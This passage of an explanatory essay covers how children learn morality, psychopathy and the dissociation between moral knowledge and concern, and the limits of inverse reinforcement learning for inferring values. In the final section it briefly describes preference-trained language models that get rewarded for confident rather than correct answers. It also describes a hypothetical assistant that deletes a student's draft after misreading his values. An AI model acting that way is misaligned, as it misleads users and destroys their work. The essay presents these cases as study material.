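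She explains the difference by how discipline makes children feel. A mild reproof makes a fearful child just anxious enough to pay attention and to feel uneasy the next time she is tempted, but a harsh one frightens her so much that she doesn't take in the lesson. A fearless child hardly notices a mild reproof, and a harsh one makes him angry without making him more anxious. But if he and his mother enjoy each other's company, he will want to cooperate with her and will take on her values. This fits fairly well with Kleiman-Weiner's external alignment, in which a child adopts the values of the people he cares about.

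A Bayesian could attribute all this to differences in data. Suppose a mother scolds two children equally often, and each scolding a child attends to doubles that child's odds that an act is wrong. A fearful child attends to nine scoldings in ten and a fearless one to three in ten. If both start at even odds, after ten scoldings the fearful child should be 99.8 per cent sure the act is wrong and the fearless one 89 per cent. Secure attachment could then affect the likelihoods, because a child who trusts his mother will learn more from each thing she says. Attachment would matter less for the fearful child because she is already almost certain.

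If this explanation is right, repetition will close the gap. After thirty reproofs, the fearless child will have attended to nine and should be as sure of the rule as the fearful child was after ten. If he still cheats, the cause must be something else. The explanation also concerns what children believe, while Kochanska mostly measured what they did. A child who waits for the experimenter to leave before cheating presumably knows that he shouldn't. If he knows the rule as well as the child who plays fair, they differ in motive, and more evidence about the rule would not remove that difference.

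Kochanska's findings are correlations. Mothers may be gentler with children who already behave well, and a mother and child may share genes that affect both her discipline and the child's temperament. These possibilities complicate any account of why gentleness predicts conscience, but they less easily explain why it does so mainly in fearful children. Kochanska, Nazan Aksan and Mary Joy (2007) found that fearfulness also altered the effects of parenting in two further groups of families.

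### Learning about people and learning from them

Heyes argues that moral psychologists have been too quick to attribute whatever appears early in life to genes. She distinguishes two ways of learning from experience. Children learn *about* faces by looking at them, and would learn equally well if the people they looked at could not recognise faces themselves. But they have to learn to read aloud *from* people who can read, because what they acquire depends on what the other person already knows. Heyes calls this second kind of learning cultural.

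Parents can teach norms without intending to, because norms can "leak out" through emotional reactions that people don't control. If Mina's father looks pained whenever she grabs a toy, his expression both punishes her and gives her a clue that there is a rule against grabbing. She is learning the rule from him as long as he looks pained because he accepts it.

Children may even learn to feel other people's emotions. Heyes describes an experiment in which adults smiled while seeing someone grimace, or grimaced while seeing someone smile, only 16 times. Afterwards they were more likely than other people to smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile. She also cites a 1971 finding that newborns cry more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's. If concern for others were inborn, we would expect the opposite. Learning could explain the finding, because a baby who has often heard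 herself cry while distressed might come to associate that sound with distress.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) develops this into a general theory of how people handle norms. She proposes that people inherit implicit processes that serve many purposes and exist in many species. Children also build explicit processes for thinking about norms from reasoning and their understanding of other minds, as they interact with others. These explicit processes are specialised, but children inherit them through culture, not genes.

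Some evidence counts against her view. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns were more distressed by another newborn's cry than by their own, the reverse of the 1971 result. Their own finding, if it holds, would also be hard to attribute to learning. On leaked emotions, *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an experiment in which children watched a group use an unfamiliar device. When the group's actions conflicted with its emotional reactions, the children were guided more by the actions. This is a problem for the idea that children learn mostly from reactions, though they may pay more attention to reactions when someone gets hurt.

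A more general objection is that a father's pained look can punish Mina only if she minds it. Reinforcement can explain why she minds if his smiles have usually come with food and comfort, but that explanation has to start with something she wanted without learning to want it. Heyes can accept this because she allows for inherited processes that are not specifically moral.

Heyes's argument is also compatible with both Bayesian and reinforcement learning, since she counts both as general-purpose processes. In one of her examples, a child in a Hindu family tests hypotheses about whom to bow to by checking each guess against other people's reactions. Her strongest point is that models and laboratory experiments can show how children *could* learn morality, but researchers need to observe everyday life to find out how they do. Few of the studies that support either kind of learning include such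 observations.

### Knowing what is fair and doing it

Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) gave children aged three to eight some stickers and asked how many they should share with another child. Children of all ages said they should share equally. But the younger ones kept most of the stickers, while the oldest tended to divide them evenly. The younger children also predicted correctly that they would keep more, so they had not simply given in to an unexpected temptation.

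Differences between societies also appear late. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), children protest at norm violations from about age three, but differences between societies in children's generosity start to grow only at about seven to ten. In one study it reviews, German children aged six to nine were more likely to share if the experimenter said they could share as they thought they ought to than if she said they could share as they wished. The children already knew a norm, but being reminded of it affected whether they followed it.

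A single learner who picked up norms at three and acted on them straight away would not produce this gap. To explain it, a Bayesian would have to say that children also learn something else by seven or eight, such as that others will think badly of them if they are selfish. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found that children could infer how generous people were in an unfamiliar setting and change their own behaviour to match. New information can therefore affect what children do as well as what they know. But the children may have been adapting to the people around them without coming to care any more about those they shared with.

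The developmental studies can therefore distinguish learning a norm from acting on it, but they can't distinguish a strong inborn prior from one that a child formed in her first two or three years. They also can't show whether fear and attachment affect conscience by changing what a child believes, because nobody has measured each child's evidence, beliefs and behaviour when alone together over several years. A single inferential learner might be enough to explain conscience if children who had the same evidence and beliefs also behaved alike when alone, but not if fearful children and securely attached children still behaved better than others who knew the rules equally well.

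## Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. It affects about 1 per cent of the general population and 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners, according to *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* (Prosser, Friston and colleagues, 2018). Adults with the disorder seem to know moral rules as well as anyone, yet they break them. If so, they differ from other people in motive and not in belief, a comparison that the studies of fearful and fearless children did not allow.

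In prisons, researchers usually measure psychopathy with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. The items cover a deceitful and grandiose manner, shallow feelings, an impulsive way of life, and antisocial behaviour. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* gives the usual threshold for psychopathy as 25 or 30 points out of 40. As Prosser and colleagues stress, psychopathy is a matter of degree, so people above the threshold are not a separate kind of person. Studies of students and the general public mostly use questionnaires, with questions such as whether people stupid enough to get cheated deserve it.

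Children cannot be diagnosed with psychopathy, but some show unusually little guilt or empathy. Viding and McCrory (2018) explain in *Understanding the development of psychopathy* that children with these callous-unemotional traits are at higher risk of psychopathy in adulthood. Researchers measure the traits with questionnaires such as the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits.

### The dissociation argument

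Psychopathy is the basis of an argument that people learn morality by more than one process:

1. If one process did all moral learning, a fault in it would impair moral knowledge and moral concern together.
2. In psychopathy, moral knowledge is largely intact, while concern for others and learning from punishment are impaired.
3. So more than one process is at work.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe the pattern in the second premise as a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. According to one of the best-known theories of psychopathy, the knowledge is not normal. The psychologist James Blair noted that many animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, as a dog does by baring its throat. He proposed that people have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, which makes another person's distress unpleasant and interrupts aggression.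 On this account, a child who hits someone and sees them cry will come to feel bad at the mere thought of hitting.

Blair later described this as a form of reinforcement learning. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (2007), he proposes that the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, links harmful acts with the victim's distress. It passes the resulting expectation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, which steers the person away from the act. In *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* (2017), he argues that both moral development and moral judgement depend on such emotional learning.

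Blair's theory therefore involves a specialised mechanism, but it predicts that people who lack it will have trouble telling moral rules from conventional ones. Evidence that they have no such trouble would count against his theory and strengthen the dissociation argument.

### What people with psychopathy know

Blair tested his prediction in 1995 on ten patients with psychopathy and ten without, all from British secure hospitals. He asked whether acts such as hitting someone or talking in class would still be wrong if an authority allowed them. The patients with psychopathy did not distinguish between the two kinds of act. But the philosopher Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that they erred in an unexpected direction. They tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas people who had never learned to mind a victim's distress should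 have said that hitting was fine if allowed. Perhaps the patients were trying to look reformed, in which case their answers show little about what they knew.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were morally wrong and half only conventionally wrong, then asking them which were which. The total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately prisoners sorted the acts, although IQ and some parts of the checklist did. This is better evidence than Blair's, because the sample was larger and a prisoner who wanted to make a good impression could do so only by sorting the acts correctly. However, the test measures only a narrow kind of knowledge, since the anthropologist who knew which acts the villagers condemned, and did not care, would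 also have passed it.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas such as Footbridge. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which score reasons based on general principles higher than self-interested ones. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

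These figures are evidence against a gross moral deficit, but neither kind of test measures moral knowledge well. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may know that most people would condemn doing so. Judging by the studies Marshall and colleagues list, only about 340 of the participants were assessed with a version of Hare's checklist. Most of the others were students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires, so the average is weak evidence about people with severe psychopathy.

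More specific differences do appear when a judgement depends on how much weight someone gives to the victim. Young and colleagues found that prisoners with psychopathy judged accidental harms more permissible than other prisoners did. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports three studies in which the effect of psychopathic traits seemed to depend on whether people had to treat a victim's distress, particularly fear, as a reason against an act. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) tested 102 students in France and found that those with strong psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they thought acceptable.

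Marshall and colleagues also reviewed studies that asked people which considerations matter to their moral judgements. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26), fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). If Blair's theory is right, the correlation should be much stronger for harm than for purity, since disgust at impurity does not depend on anyone's distress. The correlation was strongest for harm, but the gap between harm and the other concerns was not reliable.

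*Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, by Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, comes closest to showing a dissociation between moral judgement and moral concern within the same people. The study measured both in 121 students and 205 other adults. People with higher psychopathy scores were less concerned about preventing harm and promoting justice, but their moral judgement showed no deficit. However, the participants were not patients or prisoners, and a questionnaire about which concerns are relevant also partly tests judgement.

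Another study gives less support to the claim of intact knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which American online workers judged either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. People with psychopathic traits should give unusual answers only about their own views if they understand society's standards but reject them, and to both questions if they misunderstand the standards. The review concludes that rejection and misunderstanding both seem to matter. However, some of the apparent misunderstanding may be carelessness, because people who are indifferent to society's standards have little reason to think hard about them.

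### Whether the concern is missing

The psychologists Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths and the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen accept that people with psychopathy have largely normal moral judgement, but doubt that they have the emotional deficits that theories of psychopathy attribute to them. If both moral knowledge and concern are intact, there is no dissociation between them to explain.

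A 2025 review co-written by Sonya McLaren, which Palo Alto University summarises, covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's psychopathy checklists. Of the 1,672 effects in these studies, 89 per cent were not statistically significant. Most of the tests asked people to describe their own empathy or to recognise emotions in faces and voices.

A count of significant results is a crude measure, because small studies often miss real effects. The studies averaged about 87 participants, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 80 per cent of the time. A detection rate of only 11 per cent implies a true correlation of about 0.08. The average deficit on these tests is therefore probably small, although a few larger deficits could be hidden among many effects of zero.

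But the tests may not measure concern for others, which is what the dissociation argument is about. A torturer can recognise pain without caring about it, and someone who cares about nobody can say on a questionnaire that he does. The review is therefore good evidence against a general failure to recognise emotions, but weaker evidence against a lack of concern. A better measure of concern would be what people give up for others, as in the experiments in which participants traded money for themselves against electric shocks for a stranger.

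Hare's checklist can't settle the matter either. Two of its items are lack of remorse and lack of empathy, so a study that uses it to select people partly selects them for the indifference the study is meant to explain. But a high total does not guarantee indifference. Only four of the 20 items concern shallow feelings (lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusing responsibility), and the other 16 are worth up to 32 points. Someone could therefore score 30 and receive the diagnosis with no points for any of those four.

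Jalava and Griffiths conclude from this variety, and from inconsistent findings about the brain, that people with the diagnosis may have little else in common. They also suspect that researchers have made the evidence look more consistent than it is. Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths* describes a study in which Jalava, Griffiths and two colleagues compared reviews of brain research with the original findings. The reviews reported proportionally fewer null results than the original studies. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that the legal system has misused the diagnosis on the basis of such research.

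Defenders reply that psychopathy predicts what people do. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, which pools earlier reviews, calls it one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders. In *Reliability and validity of the psychopathy checklist-revised*, Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), including Hare himself, defend the checklist as a way of assessing the risk of violence in institutions. This reply does not help the dissociation argument much, because the checklist gives points for past crimes, which would predict future ones even if nobody assessed with it lacked concern.

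In another reply to the sceptics, a journal article excerpted in Ethical Psychology (2022) objects that an earlier review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths considered only traditional dilemmas. In these, the option that breaks a rule always saves more people, so an unusual answer could reflect either greater attention to consequences or less respect for rules. Newer experiments vary the rule and the consequences separately, and find substantial differences among people with strong psychopathic traits, who conform less to moral norms.

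The dissociation argument can also still hold if people diagnosed with psychopathy don't all have the same disorder. It requires only that some people know the rules but lack concern because of a fault in learning, and averaging over a mixed group could hide them. To find them, researchers would have to test each person's knowledge of the rules, choices to make sacrifices for others, and learning, without using the checklist to decide who lacks concern.

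### Learning when to hold back

Experiments on the other impairment in the second premise, poor learning from punishment, go back further. In a passive avoidance task, numbers appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant can press a button or wait. Pressing wins money for some numbers and loses it for others, so the participant has to learn by trial and error when to press and when to do nothing.

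Suppose each press at 47 loses a point, and a model-free learner starts by valuing a press there at 0. Waiting is always worth 0, and he chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 3. The table compares a typical learner, who corrects that value by half the prediction error, with one who corrects it by a tenth and one who corrects it by half but feels a loss only a fifth as strongly.

| Punished presses so far | Typical learner's chance of pressing again | Slow learner's | Insensitive learner's |
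|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 7% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 5% | 12% | 35% |

A slow learner and a learner who is insensitive to losses behave identically after the first loss. The slow learner gradually learns not to press, while the insensitive learner keeps pressing because the losses hardly bother him, even though he may know that the number 47 loses money. An experimenter who records only the total number of errors will confuse the two, although only the slow learner has a fault in learning.

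Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) gave prisoners a task of this kind. Those with psychopathy pressed more often than other prisoners at numbers that lost money. But when the task involved only avoiding losses, with no rewards to pursue, they did as well as the others. An inability to learn from punishment would have caused errors in both versions. Newman attributed the errors to attention, arguing that once people with psychopathy are pursuing a reward, they fail to notice signs that they should stop.

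Brain imaging has not settled which explanation is right. Theories like Blair's predict that the amygdala will respond weakly to distress and threat. van de Groep, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, cite a meta-analysis that found a weaker response in young people with conduct problems, and others that found no difference in young people or adults. Most studies of psychopathic traits and the amygdala report null results. In one group of adolescents who had first been arrested as children, those who were still antisocial had a stronger amygdala response to losing money. Those with more callous-unemotional traits had a weaker amygdala response during fear learning, but also to rewards.

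Computational studies can in principle distinguish the columns of the table. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) compared 21 students with high scores for callous and manipulative traits and 22 with low scores, chosen from 411 screened. Each student saw four abstract pictures 60 times. For each picture, either pressing a key or not pressing it was the better choice, and that choice led to the better outcome 80 per cent of the time. The stakes were 10 yen, either won or lost. Oba and colleagues then estimated a separate learning rate for each kind of surprise and how strongly each student responded to outcomes.

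The two groups made similar numbers of errors, responded equally strongly to outcomes, and had nearly the same learning rate after losing money (0.16 for the high scorers and 0.15 for the low scorers). They differed in how much they learned from avoiding a loss, with average rates of 0.33 for the high scorers and 0.49 for the low scorers (*d* is about 0.66). Suppose a student expects an act to cost her 5 yen on average and then loses nothing. A high scorer would raise her estimate to about −3.4 yen and a low scorer to −2.5. This pattern fits poorly with the theory that punishment leaves no impression on people high in psychopathy, which would predict that high scorers learn less from losses.

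The result also had little support in a second experiment, with 55 students. Psychopathic traits had almost no overall correlation with learning from avoided losses (−0.06). A relationship appeared only among students who were not impulsive, and it was barely statistically significant. Callous traits went with *faster* learning from rewards and, among anxious students, with faster learning from losses. The experiment compared many learning rates and traits, so some of these results are probably due to chance. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) found a different pattern, in which people with certain psychopathic traits relied less on both what they had learned about rewards and a partner's advice. So the clearest evidence of a deficit is still how prisoners behave when punishment competes with reward, and that deficit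 may be in attention.

### How a single learner could produce the pattern

Even if the second premise were secure, a single learner might show normal knowledge and little concern without any fault in how it learns. Suppose Mina's father, in Kleiman-Weiner's model, put no weight on anyone else's welfare but could still make inferences as well as before. He would work out which rules are in force and whom his neighbours will blame for breaking them, so he would know as much about morality as before, but he would follow the rules only when it suited him.

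A defender of several mechanisms will ask where the weights come from. If children acquire them through attachment, as in Kleiman-Weiner's model, then a second process is involved. But if people are born with them, a lack of concern is not a failure of learning, and the dissociation argument no longer applies. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between children with extreme callous-unemotional traits and other children. Concern could still be learned, because a gene that made a child indifferent to crying would deprive her of the experience from which, in Blair's theory, other children learn to care.

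The first premise is also weak because some lessons are easier than others. Children can distinguish moral wrongs such as hitting from breaches of convention such as talking in class by about the age of three. A single learner that worked at a third of the normal speed might be badly behind at four and still know the distinction perfectly by thirty, especially if adults had repeated the rule hundreds of times. Concern for others could depend on subtler or rarer evidence and never catch up. Adults' normal scores on an easy test therefore don't show that they learned the rules at the normal speed. Researchers could check this by teaching new rules to children with callous-unemotional traits and counting how many examples they need. Finding the opposite pattern, normal concern with great difficulty learning rules, would also help, because a single slow learner could not easily produce both patterns.

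Prosser and colleagues offer an explicitly Bayesian account of two psychopathic traits, lack of remorse and an inflated view of oneself. They use predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its beliefs when the predictions fail. How far it corrects them depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable the brain takes a belief or evidence to be. Prosser and colleagues argue that people with these traits have entrenched false beliefs about themselves, which protect them from shame and worthlessness.

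Holding a good opinion of oneself with high precision could prevent remorse. Suppose a man rates himself 8 on a scale from −10, worthless, to 10, superb. A woman he has cheated tells him what it did to her, and her account, taken alone, would put him at −4. If he gives his own opinion and her evidence equal precision, he will end at 2, which may be painful enough to feel like remorse. If he gives his opinion 19 times the precision of her evidence, he will end at 7.4. He understands what she said and which rule he broke, but his opinion of himself has hardly changed.

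This would let a single Bayesian system produce normal moral knowledge and little remorse. But the extreme precision needs explaining, and Prosser and colleagues explain it by saying that it keeps shame away. Someone who keeps a belief because giving it up would hurt is acting on a motive, much like the one in Mandelbaum's psychological immune system, and not responding to evidence. The framework can still describe this in Bayesian terms, because it represents what an agent wants as what the agent expects. It describes a man who cannot bear shame as having a strong prior that he will not feel any. Representing desires as priors makes it possible to fit a great many motives into one Bayesian system, so the fact that the description works is not much evidence against separate mechanisms.

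The account makes predictions that differ from Blair's. If remorseless people are defending their self-image, they should react normally to a stranger's distress when somebody else caused it, since nothing threatens their opinion of themselves. Blair would expect a weak reaction in that case too. The self-image account also predicts that they will resist evidence that they are bad at cards or unpopular at work, and that they will show more remorse if therapy makes shame easier to bear. Blair's theory gives no reason to expect either result. Even if all these predictions were correct, the account would explain only the two traits that Prosser and colleagues modelled, not why a child might fail to care about others.

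### Early and late damage to the same region

Studying people with brain injuries is a different way to separate learning morality from acting on it. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often become irresponsible and show little guilt or concern, though their intelligence is unchanged. They can usually still explain what a person ought to do in a social or moral conflict. They learned morality before the injury, which seems to have spared that knowledge but removed much of its influence on their behaviour.

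Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle and the other had a tumour removed. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they lied, stole and attacked people, showed no remorse, and did not change their behaviour when others punished them. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

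Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later compared patients whose ventromedial region was damaged during development with patients whose damage occurred in adulthood. Those with early damage were more likely to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, whereas those with late damage rejected such acts, as other people do. People with psychopathy gave answers like those of the early group, which counts against the claim that their moral judgement is intact.

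So early damage seems to impair moral reasoning and concern together, as we would expect from a fault in a single learner if the first premise of the dissociation argument is true. But an injury can disable several neighbouring mechanisms at once, so the joint impairment doesn't show that a single mechanism is responsible for both. There are also very few cases, and a child who behaves badly from the start will have unusual experiences with parents, teachers and friends, which could also affect what the child learns.

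The early cases are harder to reconcile with Nichols's view that children learn moral rules by general statistical inference. These patients learned language and facts about the world normally, so their general ability to learn from evidence seems to have been intact. If they failed to learn moral rules, moral learning must require something more, perhaps the emotional response to punishment that both of Anderson's patients lacked. However, the tests they did badly on ask people to give reasons or to approve of acts, and someone who cares only about himself may give selfish answers even when he knows the rules well. Aharoni's sorting task, which requires only knowing what other people condemn, would help show whether these patients had failed to learn the rules or had learned them and did not care.

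## How values are inferred from behaviour, and what is assumed

A psychologist can ask a prisoner which acts other people condemn, and so test what he knows separately from what he cares about. An observer who has only a record of someone's behaviour must infer both at once. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main family of methods for doing this, looks for rewards that would make the person's acts sensible.

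Engineers infer reward functions from behaviour for two purposes. Some want a robot to copy an expert, and a wrong reward function does no harm to that goal if the robot performs well. Others want to learn what a person values, perhaps so that a machine can act for her in situations where nobody has observed her, and they need a reward function close to the true one.

### From acts to a reward function

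The method describes a person's situation as a set of states, with some acts available in each. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each act. A reward function *R* gives a number for each step, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The value of doing act *a* in state *s* includes everything it leads to:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

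The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and "max" means that the person does the best she can from there on.

Suppose Mina's cousin has the truck and there is another one upstairs. Mina can grab his or spend two minutes fetching the other. Playing with a truck is worth 10 to her, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per minute, so a truck in two minutes is worth 8.1 now. The observer is considering two reward functions. In one, the cousin's crying makes no difference to Mina, and in the other it lowers her reward by 6.

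| Reward function | Value of grabbing | Value of fetching | Probability that she fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying makes no difference | 10 | 8.1 | 0.13 |
| Crying costs her 6 | 4 | 8.1 | 0.98 |

The last column uses noisily rational choice with a β of 1, the same formula as in Kleiman-Weiner's model. If the observer starts at even odds and sees Mina climb the stairs, he should be 88 per cent sure that she minds the crying. Climbing stairs is not pleasant in itself, and it is evidence only because the observer works out where she is going.

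*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines three common assumptions about how people choose. The simplest is that they always choose the best act. The second is that their choices are noisily rational. The third, maximum causal entropy, is that they balance reward against keeping their behaviour as random as possible.

If people always choose the best act, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since every act is then as good as any other. Early methods chose among the many rewards that fit by adding a further rule, such as preferring the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's acts to get a probability distribution over reward functions. With noisily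 rational choice, the posterior is

*P*(*R* | acts) ∝ *P*(*R*) × Πₜ [exp(β*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*′))]

Each act contributes one factor to the likelihood, the probability that someone with reward function *R* would have chosen it. The *Q* values depend on *R*, so the observer has to solve the person's whole planning problem again for each candidate reward function.

Even unlimited data on behaviour cannot distinguish between some reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives Mina −0.9 for climbing the stairs and +1 a minute later, when she reaches the top. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the two cancel, so she will behave as if neither existed as long as the house stays the same. But if someone puts a gate at the top of the stairs, she will get the −0.9 for climbing and never the +1. Skalse and Abate conclude that, under any of the standard models, an inferred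 reward function may lead to the wrong acts once the consequences of acts change. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a person's values in order to act for her in new situations.

### Whose reasoning is Bayesian

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer reasons by Bayes' rule, but Mina doesn't have to. If she learned to leave trucks alone by model-free reinforcement, the observer could replace the noisily rational formula with the probability that such a learner would act as she did, and then update as usual. An observer could also study someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly without ever using the rule, by picking the reward function that makes the data most probable.

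Experiments in which people violate Bayes' rule are therefore not evidence against using the rule to infer their values, though they do affect which likelihoods the observer should use. Proof that people learn as Bayesians would also not show that the standard likelihood is correct, because that formula assumes the person already knows what each act leads to and what she wants, and so has nothing left to learn.

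### Comparisons and lessons

Preference learning replaces a record of acts with choices between pairs of options. If someone values A at *r*(A) and B at *r*(B), the usual model gives the probability that she prefers A as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

In a noisily rational choice model with two options and a β of 1, if people choose A three times out of four, A's inferred value is 1.1 higher than B's.

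Developers use this method to train language models. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second program learns from many comparisons to score answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. The formula converts whatever people pick into reward. If raters cannot check which of two answers is correct and tend to pick the more confident one, confident answers will earn more reward, even if every rater wants the truth.

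In the methods described so far, the person acts or answers questions without planning what the observer will infer. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot play a game with the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach the robot. Suppose Mina's father likes tea and coffee equally. On his own he makes one or the other at random, so a robot that sees him make coffee has 2 to 1 evidence that he likes only coffee rather than both equally. If he knows that the robot is learning from him, he can make a cup of each. The robot can also learn more from seeing a teacher make only coffee, because one who liked both would have made both.

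This gain depends on the person teaching in the way the robot's program assumes. A father who makes only coffee because he is in a hurry will now mislead the robot more than before. Ho and colleagues found in experiments that people use praise and punishment as messages. This suggests that people do teach, but it doesn't establish that they teach in the way any particular program assumes.

### What the standard model assumes about a person

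Applied to a week of Mina's behaviour, the posterior formula above uses a single reward function, so her actions on Monday and Friday count as evidence about the same values. If she grew fond of her cousin on Wednesday, the observer will infer an average of her values before and after the change. The formula assumes that values stay fixed during observation, which is false for people who are learning new values at the time.

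The formula also assumes that Mina has correct beliefs about consequences. Suppose grabbing a truck is worth *t* − *p* to her, where *t* is how much she likes trucks and *p* is how likely she thinks a scolding is. If she likes trucks a great deal (*t* = 1) and knows that her father usually scolds (*p* = 0.8), grabbing is worth 0.2. It is also worth 0.2 if she likes trucks only a little (*t* = 0.3) and wrongly thinks he rarely scolds (*p* = 0.1). An observer who assumes that she knows the true risk will conclude in both cases that she likes trucks a great deal.

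Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward function and the person's beliefs together. They use Bayes' rule with a prior that favours accurate beliefs and whose strength can be adjusted. The strength matters because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, behaviour alone often cannot show whether someone values an outcome highly or is too optimistic about achieving it. They tested the method on simulated robots, which provides evidence that it can reproduce skilled performance, but not that it recovers anyone's values.

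In the standard model, the same process produces every act. Mina compares *Q* values both when she plans a treat and when she snatches a toy without thinking, so a habit that no longer serves its purpose will look like a desire. The model also assumes that this process never changes. Experiments that Maier and colleagues published in 2025 make that harder to believe, because participants changed how much they relied on moral rules within 13 short stories.

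Finally, the model treats mistakes as random. Mistakes that lose more value are less likely, but they do not otherwise favour any direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. He has underestimated the work, as people usually do. If meeting a deadline is worth 2 more to him than missing it, and β is 1, the model gives him a 12 per cent chance of choosing a schedule that makes him late. The probability that he is late for ten papers in a row is then below one in a billion, so an observer who sees this happen will conclude that he doesn't mind missing deadlines, and will become more confident of it with more data.

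An observer who starts from a different wrong assumption can infer a different wrong value. If the observer assumes that the student gives in to immediate pleasures, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine a helpful program that deletes his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

### Three explanations of the same conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that how a person makes mistakes cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and produce the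 observed behaviour regardless.

Suppose Mina's father helps his brother move house whenever he asks. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of helping | Value of refusing | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the act with the highest value |
| He is perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the act with the lowest value |
| He has no goals | 0 | 0 | Helps his brother, whatever the values are |

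All three explanations predict that he will help. The same three kinds of explanation can be given for everything else he does, so watching him in more situations won't show which is right. But a machine designed to serve him would need to know. It should make it easier for him to help if he is rational and stop him from helping if he is perverse, while if the third explanation is right, nothing it does matters to him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function that fits his behaviour and under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

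When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function generates the father's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of his behaviour alone. All three explanations in the table come close to this minimum, because a few extra instructions are enough to turn a description of his behaviour into any of them.

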